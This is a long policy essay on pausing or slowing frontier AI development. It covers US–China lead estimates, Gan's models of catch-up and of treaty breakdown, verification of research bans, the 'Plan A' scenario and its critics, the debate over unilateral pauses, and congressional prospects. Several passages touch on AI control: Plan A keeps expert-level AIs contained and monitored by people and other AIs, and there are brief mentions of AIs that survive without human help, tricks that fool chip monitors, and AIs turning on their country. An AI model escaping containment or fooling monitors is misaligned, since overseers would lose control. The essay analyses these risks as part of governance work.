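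The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, if so, racing is self-defeating because it raises the risks of war between great powers, losing control of AI and undermining liberal democracy. This is a good argument for both countries to stop together, but it's less useful to a president who expects the other country to continue.

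### How long is the American lead?

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Scher and colleagues estimated about six months, and both figures are judgements.

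Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) what the AI Futures Project's numbers imply. In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and by borrowing from the leader. Borrowing closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer to a leader that has stopped. If u is borrowed progress divided by the follower's own progress at the moment the leader halts, then

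catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

If the catch-up time is 12 months and the lead is six months, the ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Borrowing would then supply 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. The claim that China depends mostly on American work is therefore an inference from two guesses, the catch-up time and the lead, and is fairly sensitive to them.

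If the claim is right, though, American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks America should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

Weak security also counts against racing. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign government, so China might get superhuman AI right after those companies build it. Slowing down while rushing to improve security could leave America further ahead when it matters. In one of Gan's simulations, halving the rate at which the follower borrows from the leader adds about three months to its catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months. Gan doesn't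 estimate what either change would cost or assess whether it's possible.

America also leads in chips. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the country in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which calls the lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition. Sanders's proposed freeze on data centres would directly reduce this lead, while a rule about how companies use the chips they already have would not.

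### Slowing down while a rival races

Gan also tested the domestic pacing options with a rival going at full speed. The simulation starts from the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The chance rises to 80% when a second country is racing behind.

| What the leading country does | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger from both | Chance if both countries finish |
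|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Puts 5% of compute into capabilities, 25% into safety and 70% into serving customers | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months with all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Limits the monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The monthly risk limit, which the AI Futures Project likes best, does worst under competition between countries. It slows development most when AI is already very capable, which gives a rival country time to catch up at the most dangerous stage. The fixed compute shares spread the delay more evenly. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because Gan's risk limit stays where the government set it, while the AI Futures Project would relax the limit if China sped up.

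The two columns matter more than the ranking. In the first, Gan assumes, without deriving it, that the country that finishes first also makes the other's AI safe, perhaps by intervening. In the second, the follower keeps going, and even the best policy in the table leaves an 86% chance of catastrophe. The numbers are only as reliable as the 75% they start from, but they suggest that one country acting alone can gain about a year, and that the year is much less useful if nobody uses it to reach an agreement.

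### What would inspectors have to see?

A domestic rule on audits or liability needs no Chinese cooperation. A joint limit does, and the policies ask for different things.

A complete halt gives inspectors the clearest rule, because any frontier training run is a violation. But they would need to find nearly all the chips, since a country could break the agreement at a single hidden site. The AI Futures Project thinks countries that hadn't prepared might have to shut down most of their AI chips until inspectors had better tools.

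Compute shares are easier for governments to accept, since companies can keep selling and improving their products. But they are harder to check, because an inspector has to know what each job is for. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that totals such as training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, reveal too little to rule out covert development. A risk limit is even harder to check, because American and Chinese assessors would have to examine each other's unreleased models and agree on a probability. The two governments might struggle even to agree on who the assessors should be.

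A milder limit still requires looking for hidden sites. But it may reduce the temptation to build one, because a secret project gains less of an advantage when competitors are still advancing their own AI.

A ban on research, like the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty, is the hardest thing to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such a ban, including whistleblower rewards, interviews, code reviews and sting operations.

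Small experiments are the main problem. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out around half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty exempts clusters twice that size, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, however, so a secret researcher would eventually want a big cluster. Inspectors could review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and reject methods they had never seen. Somebody could still discover a better algorithm, but it would be harder to use.

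People are easier to watch than small clusters, at least for now. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, and guesses that making the work illegal would cut the effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls that figure speculative. Once AI can do the research, a secret project would need only compute, and Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest challenge. He relies mainly on whistleblowers and spies to find them.

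Legal rights of inspection may help less than they appear to. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which can't refuse, but no member has ever done so. Scher also warns that governments could turn several of the 28 methods against political opponents or legitimate research.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes an agreement designed to work without trust. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

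In the scenario, the United States and China make the deal in 2029 and begin with the chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, then use sales records to trace the chips already sold. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of those chips. Nearly all chips would move to data centres that the other country could inspect, with equipment to show what the chips were computing. Alexander thinks that equipment would take one to two years to develop.

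Companies would then have to publish their AI research, including how they train their models, although customers' conversations could stay private. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that openness would help safety research and let the public see what values companies put into their AI. It would also let other companies and countries catch up. He wants this because he fears a few chief executives or one president controlling an army of brilliant AIs.

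Each country would regulate its own companies. In the early 2030s, the companies would develop stronger models under a shared capability ceiling, which both governments would raise at the same time. The increases would come mainly from bigger training runs, since nobody can restrict access to an algorithm after publishing it.

In the mid-2030s, both countries would pause AI development once AIs roughly matched the best human experts. Millions or billions of these AIs would work on alignment in guarded data centres, while people and other AIs monitored them. The safety case would depend on containing them, not on trusting them. If they solved alignment, people would hand over some powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, around 2040, and development would continue to superintelligence. If they didn't, the pause could continue.

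The last part of the plan makes progress reversible. The world would accumulate far more chips during the deal, so if it broke down, the race would resume at a much faster pace than before. To prevent this, the United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival government. If one country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres and expect to lose its own, which the group calls mutually assured compute destruction.

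Plan A combines pacing with a ban, though it is closer to pacing. Frontier development continues under a ceiling for several years, then stops for about five years. The group estimates a 5% to 20% chance that the plan or something like it happens, and Kokotajlo still sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does.

### The objections to Plan A

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* concentrates on the growing stock of chips. It calculates from the group's figures that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The group also estimates that every tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times as fast. By 2033 such a burst would therefore be

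5 × 5 = 25 times as fast,

and by 2040 it would be 5^4 = 625 times as fast. A burst that would take a year today would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed a few days to confirm a violation would be too late.

The threat of destruction may not be believable either. Under nuclear deterrence, a country doesn't attack because it fears retaliation. Forethought points out that in Plan A the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a rival it caught cheating, because destroying the rival's data centres would mean losing its own, and by then most of the economy might depend on them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that a government could be tempted to strike exposed data centres first, or could destroy them because of a false alarm. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as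 convenient locations rather than sovereign countries.

I think this is the weakest part of the plan, because a president would have to wreck the national economy over evidence that experts might still be arguing about.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the two countries have no procedure for settling disputes before they get that far. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue and bargain until they agree. One of the plan's authors replied that open research and improvising would still be better than the present race. That may be true, but governments usually want to know the rules before they give a rival the power to cripple them.

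The same essay warns that equipment that shows inspectors what an AI is computing could also show a government what its citizens ask the AI, and in this scenario almost everything passes through AI. According to the reply, the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use stayed private.

Publishing research is also dangerous, one reader argued in the comments on the announcement, because someone would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures Project, preferred not to restrict what researchers tell one another, because secrecy makes it harder for the public to judge risks, but it was open to harsher rules if they became politically possible. Another reader pointed out that secrecy has a similar flaw, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, either could run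 it without telling the other.

In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz's round-up of responses, a commenter replying on behalf of the modellers gave a roughly 10% chance that a secret project reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040, and closer to a 50% chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by then. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

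### How long could a pause hold?

Gan's model of an agreement gives one reason to expect a breakdown even if no one becomes less cautious. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind have both paused their work on capabilities. At each review date, each country decides whether to comply or secretly start again.

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats while the other keeps complying, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0.

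Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is p, cheating is worth 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) on average, and it stops being better than complying when p reaches about 32%. But cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than the 1.5 each country gains from cooperating, because neither will spend more than that.

Suppose monitoring would uncover a cheat at an average rate of m times a month. Gan sets its cost at 27m, so the countries will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The chance of a discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is 0.383. The country that complied therefore needs a response time of at least

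0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause there is more than enough time, because a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader. But both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more compute. A project begun one year into the pause would need 8.6 months, and one begun after two years would need 5.7. The time needed falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

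The date depends heavily on Gan's inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The compliant country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
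| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Cooperation never starts |

Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The example counts being overtaken as a strategic defeat, although in the simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain no decisive advantage by cheating.

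Supporters of a long pause should also worry that, in this model, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time, even though the 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average. To cut the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, discoveries a month. That is nearly three and a half times as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for. A government that believed one successful cheat could kill everyone would presumably pay more, but the example's values would then be different too.

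Plan A's pause lasts five years and differs from Gan's main example in two important ways. Published research would bring the countries closer together, which shortens the time to respond. On the other hand, the group's figures, as Forethought quotes them, have compute doubling only every one to three years after 2034. Gan's formula for equal countries, when a 12-month lead is decisive, gives the last month of cooperation as

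(1/g) × ln[(e^(12g) − 1) / (e^(6.89g) − 1)],

where g is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, half that of compute. If compute doubles every year, cooperation lasts about 22 months. If it doubles every three years, cooperation lasts about 60 months, long enough for the whole pause.

On these assumptions, slowing the production of chips could help a treaty as much as better inspection. Forethought suggests starting with a ban on new chip factories and data centres while software improves slowly. This would leave less idle computing power for a cheat to use. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and developers might have to rely on AI designs whose reasoning is harder for people to read.

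### Would China agree?

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and for countries to cooperate on its risks. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. It didn't propose a pause or a limit on training. A joint inspection system could fit that position, but an agreement that locked in America's lead or left American export controls untouched would be much harder to reconcile with it.

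China's latest economic plan is about getting more from its chips. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that American export controls are pushing the government to pool computing power nationally and send work to underused data centres. This is evidence of how China is responding to scarcity, but it is little help in judging whether its leaders would accept a mutual limit.

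The AI Futures Project expects China to want a deal because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this is less certain. China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and its leaders may not believe that an eight-month gap in AI could ruin them. Mowshowitz reports another view, that China might accept equality but never permanent second place. He thinks that if this is right, there may be no agreement both countries could sign. But the reply to the essay rightly points out that America would have more reason to want a deal if China did catch up.

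Both sides appeal to the history of nuclear weapons. Gan notes that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals despite deep distrust, on terms each could check. Free Beacon thinks American power did more to limit the spread of the bomb than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, because most allies gave it up in return for American protection. It also thinks Washington can't offer an equivalent guarantee for AI. Kokotajlo sees a difference that favours a deal on AI, since a country's warheads are very unlikely to turn on it, but he thinks its AIs probably would under current conditions. A government that shares his fear has a reason to stop even if it expects to win the race.

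The arms control record is less encouraging about how long a deal would last. The START agreements limited American and Russian weapons for decades, but Alexander notes that New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A's agreement would need to last about 11 years, and Scher and colleagues' treaty might need to last several decades.

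## Do milder rules prepare for a ban or prevent one?

No government could enforce Plan A or Scher and colleagues' treaty today, because none has the chip records, monitoring equipment or trained inspectors that either would need. Some of the milder rules would supply these. Supporters of a ban disagree about whether to welcome such rules, which might make a later halt possible but might also prevent one by letting companies and politicians say they had dealt with the problem.

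### Keeping a halt possible

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they one day decide they must. His model of restraint is the treaty his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted. He identifies 15 developments that could make that treaty unworkable and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
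|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need much less compute; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an AI that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of chips already sold; losing track of new production; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war between America and China |
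| Reversible | Tricks that fool chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; governments' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

Training a dangerous model is hard to reverse because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The parameters of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves copies on many machines. A developer that deleted every copy couldn't prove it to a foreign government, so inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run the model.

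None of Barnett's recommendations would stop anyone from training a model now. He wants governments to find the chips already sold and to require that new ones work only if their location can be verified. Small buyers would mostly rent computing power instead of owning chips, which would keep the hardware in large sites that inspectors can find. Developers would report their chip stockpiles, their accidents and what their models can do, and might have to accept resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. America and China could also tell each other where their large data centres are.

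Barnett thinks governments need largely the same equipment and institutions to slow AI as to halt it. He makes an exception for liability, and for laws that mainly require companies to report on their own safety frameworks, because neither depends on watching training runs closely. The argument that milder rules prepare for a ban is therefore much stronger for compute monitoring than for liability. SB 53 falls somewhere between, because in addition to safety-framework reporting it includes incident reports and whistleblower protection, both of which Barnett recommends.

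Barnett's analysis also implies a limit on how long the preparation can take. Under most of the milder rules, companies would keep training stronger models, and one of those runs could produce a model that nobody can get rid of. Even an excellent chip registry that took five years to build could become useless within a month. Barnett says there may be no warning before that point, so he wants governments to act early. A supporter of an immediate ban could agree and conclude that governments should halt training while they build the registry.

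Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He would make it illegal for a company to take a meaningful risk of killing everyone unless a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. He is more hopeful about domestic rules than international agreements, though not very hopeful about either.

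People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In his example, a country that rushes to build superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of extinction. The chance is 60% if its rival builds it first and 10% if neither rushes.

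Suppose a government values a world led by its own country at 1, a shared world at 0.75, a world led by its rival at 0.5 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that a country that rushes always finishes first. Rushing is then worth 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 if the rival also waits, but only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if the rival rushes. If q is the chance that the rival will wait, the government should wait when

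0.675q + 0.2(1 − q) > 0.5,

or when q is above about 63%. A government that could inspect its rival's data centres might be that confident. One that couldn't might rush, even if both governments would rather wait. This is a good reason to build monitoring before anyone agrees on a limit. It depends on the values, though. A government that thought a shared world less than about 56% as good as one it led would rush in any case, and so would a leader who didn't believe in the danger.

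The AI Futures Project wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if China seems determined to race. But it also supports the risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in November. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) also welcomes Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, partly as practice.

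The group doesn't expect these measures alone to gain much time. In its model, a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout, and the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland thinks safety needs many years, so in his view the milder rules matter mostly for what they might lead to.

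### How a modest law could relieve the pressure

Common Dreams reports that Casar answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and Miotti think the industry's proposals are too weak, but their criticism doesn't show that the proposals make a ban less likely.

In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos comes closer to that claim. She welcomes the call to slow down but suspects it is an effort to pre-empt government regulation just as pressure for it is growing. She asks who would choose the embedded evaluators and objects to a standards body that AI companies would have too much influence over.

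The best evidence for her suspicion is a draft bill that Anthropic had been taking around Congress, which leaked this autumn. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz calls it similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws, so a weak federal rule could have directly replaced stronger state ones. Amodei now says that states should be largely free to adopt stronger protections, and that lobbying for his five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock doubts that Anthropic will follow through, and whether it does should become clearer in the new Congress.

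Campaigners can also weaken their own demands. Connor Leahy and Gabe complain that too many supporters of a halt to AI progress ask in public only for what they consider feasible, so that others will take them seriously. If enough people do this, legislators will underestimate support for a halt, and campaigners will take legislators' lack of interest as proof that they were right to be cautious.

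*We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, published in Obsolete, is by a writer who used to favor a milder measure. For most of the time the writer spent on a book about the AI industry, their main recommendation was to "build a pause button". When more than 1,100 AI employees asked for something similar in July, the writer welcomed their letter but called a pause button wholly inadequate, with little to recommend it except that nobody could object to it.

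Mowshowitz sees that as the letter's great strength. He would have said more about extinction, but he thinks the careful wording was as strong as the signatories would accept, and that such wide support makes later action more likely.

Modest laws don't seem to have reduced the demand for a ban so far. California and New York passed their disclosure laws in 2025, and the first bill in Congress to ban superintelligence appeared the following year. But the accidents of 2026 probably explain that bill better than the laws do. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon did most to build support in Congress for acting on AI. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September, declaring that the company and OpenAI were racing to create technology that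 could destroy humanity. Without such events, a disclosure law might have satisfied many of the same legislators.

Support for a halt could also weaken even if no new law passes. Barnett expects people to grow more dependent on AI, investors to bet more on its progress, and companies to gain more money and influence for fighting restrictions.

### What happened with ozone and nuclear tests

Governments have moved from partial rules to a ban before. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs, chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the chemicals altogether, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The original agreement required governments to review the limits regularly against new scientific evidence, and chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell.

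Nuclear testing is a less encouraging case. In 1963 America, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Fallout had caused much of the public alarm, and as it declined, so did the pressure for a complete ban. America carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments didn't finish negotiating a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it still hasn't come into force.

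A release rule could have the same effect as the 1963 treaty if it protected people from the harm they notice while companies continued more dangerous work internally. A disclosure law is less likely to do this, since incident reports give people new reasons to worry. The ozone case is hard to repeat because a refrigerator can run on another chemical, while AI companies have nothing comparable to sell in place of a more capable model. Scientists could also measure the ozone layer, but nobody can measure the risk from AI nearly as well. Still, legislators could copy the ozone treaty's scheduled reviews, so that tightening the rules wouldn't require a new campaign each time.

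Barnett draws on nuclear history too, citing the inspections under the START treaties. Those inspections are encouraging evidence about verification, but they are little help in judging whether milder rules lead to stricter ones. Two or three well-known cases can't show which outcome is more common, and both superpowers already had nuclear weapons when they began to negotiate.

### Should a worried company stop by itself?

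Supporters of a global pause also disagree about what to do until one exists. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the Plan A scenario, criticises the strategy "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). Under the definition Mowshowitz quotes, companies worried about alignment must stop even if their rivals carry on. Under SURA, worried employees should also quit, including safety staff, and a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI without waiting for others.

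Alexander would still prefer a global pause, but he thinks the world probably won't get one, so he wants to protect a fallback he calls Plan C. In Vitalik Buterin's description (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the companies that take alignment seriously would first build as large a lead as they could. Just before AI became truly dangerous, they would pause together and use the lead to make one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before less careful companies caught up. If the careful companies stop now and their best people leave, nobody will be able to do this.

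How much that matters depends on whether the fallback would work. Alexander gives a very well-executed version more than a 90% chance of working, and puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks it is extremely unrealistic to expect anyone to solve alignment on their own with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

Mowshowitz accepts that SURA would hurt the fallback if everyone followed it, and he agrees with Alexander that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, since nobody knows which will happen. But he argues that a few resignations are different from a mass departure and can help by alerting the public, as Coxon's did. He rejects the idea that it is acceptable to build something that might kill everyone if somebody else would build it anyway. He also disputes Alexander's claim that people worried about AI have reached a consensus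 in favour of SURA.

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop its frontier training, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if other companies didn't follow. It could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. This would preserve most of what Alexander wants to protect, although the company would lose some of its lead. OpenAI's September pause was different because the company tied resuming to its own safeguards and asked nothing of its competitors.

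*A frontier AI company should shut down* defends the stronger position. It concedes that one company's closure probably wouldn't produce cooperation or sensible regulation, but argues that closing is a better bet than racing ahead while doing some safety research.

Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the fallback itself. He thinks, with medium confidence, that it amounts to the same plan as an open race for dominance. In both, people who believe they are the good ones hurry to build something dangerous before the bad ones can. He prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. If every company that thought itself careful followed Alexander's plan, they would all speed up. A Chinese developer watching this also cannot reliably tell whether an American company that is accelerating intends to stop later.

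### How a bad ban could backfire

A careless ban could leave the world in more danger than before. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 essay on pausing AI, considers a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves people free to improve algorithms and build more chips. When the ban ended, development could move much faster than if nobody had paused. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, two years of better algorithms would make the same chips about 36 times as effective for training, although the ban would probably slow some of that research. If nothing terrible had happened by the time the ban ended, people might also decide that its supporters had raised a false alarm.

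The essay warns that a ban full of loopholes could do a different kind of damage by working like an honour system, in which the people most worried about AI stopped developing it and the least worried continued. These two problems help explain why Scher and colleagues' treaty is so intrusive.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation between a supporter of a pause and antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs. antra argues that a country can profit from a secret AI immediately, whereas it has to reveal a nuclear weapon to deter anyone with it. In antra's view, chips would spread through the black market as soon as traders expected strict rules. Small-scale research would also become worthwhile, which it rarely is today because the big laboratories get the same results first. antra doubts that a ban on training could last more than three or four years before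 somebody broke it.

antra also expects lobbyists to shape the rules and politics to make it almost impossible to lift them. Even if there were a 50% chance of good regulation after a disaster, antra argues, there would be a 50% chance of bad regulation that permanently damaged alignment work.

The pause supporter replied that this is a reason to work out a plan such as Plan A in advance, because politicians would do worse without one. Still, the supporter came away doubting that a pause before any disaster was feasible. But antra expects some regulation whatever anyone recommends, which strengthens the case for careful drafting. The warning about the black market also suggests that a government should register chips before it announces any limit on training, so that owners have less time to hide them.

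Carlsmith worries that a clumsy attempt at restraint could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He also points out that stopping AI development is simpler than deciding when it may resume. Countries that wanted to judge each other's new models might have to share secret algorithms, and the agency approving new models could gain a dangerous amount of power.

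### What the new Congress could pass

Americans generally want more caution. Wiblin reports that four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to "keep AI safety rules even if it slows down development", and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He doesn't give the full questions, but as he words it, the first is about safety rules, not a ban, so Amodei and Sanders could both cite it as support.

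Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January. They need 60 senators to get past a filibuster, so four Republicans could be enough. Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have already pressed for action on AI.

President Trump, who opposes binding rules on AI, is a much bigger obstacle. In September he said that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Congress needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Noahpinion mentions rumours that Trump's advisers want him to do something, but he has shown little sign of changing his mind.

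The table combines Wiblin's judgements about what could pass with the use each measure would have in a later halt.

| Measure | Prospects, according to Wiblin | Use in a later halt |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft | Could win broad support in both parties | Keeps a dangerous model from spreading |
| Stronger export controls and action against smuggling | Probably has a majority in both parties | Leaves fewer chips that inspectors can't find |
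| Whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress, kill switches | May have enough support to survive a veto | Tells officials when to act, and lets them stop a system |
| More money for CAISI | Could go into a bill that the president can't easily veto | Provides trained staff |
| A compulsory slowdown | Too few votes to override a veto | Buys time directly |

Wiblin suggests that Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. Any company that failed would be banned from training those models until it fixed the problem, but the measure might attract senators who would never vote for something called a pause. Congress can also hold hearings without the president's agreement, and Wiblin would make company staff testify under oath about the models they are training now and any safety tests they haven't published.

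He doesn't think these measures will be enough, and guesses that overcoming a veto would take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack. After a severe shock, legislators who knew little about AI might have to act within days, under pressure from an angry public. Wiblin expects them to rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence", because it is easy to explain. He therefore wants people to draft good laws now. Sanders and Casar, for example, have far more time to narrow their bill's definitions today than they would in the week after a disaster.
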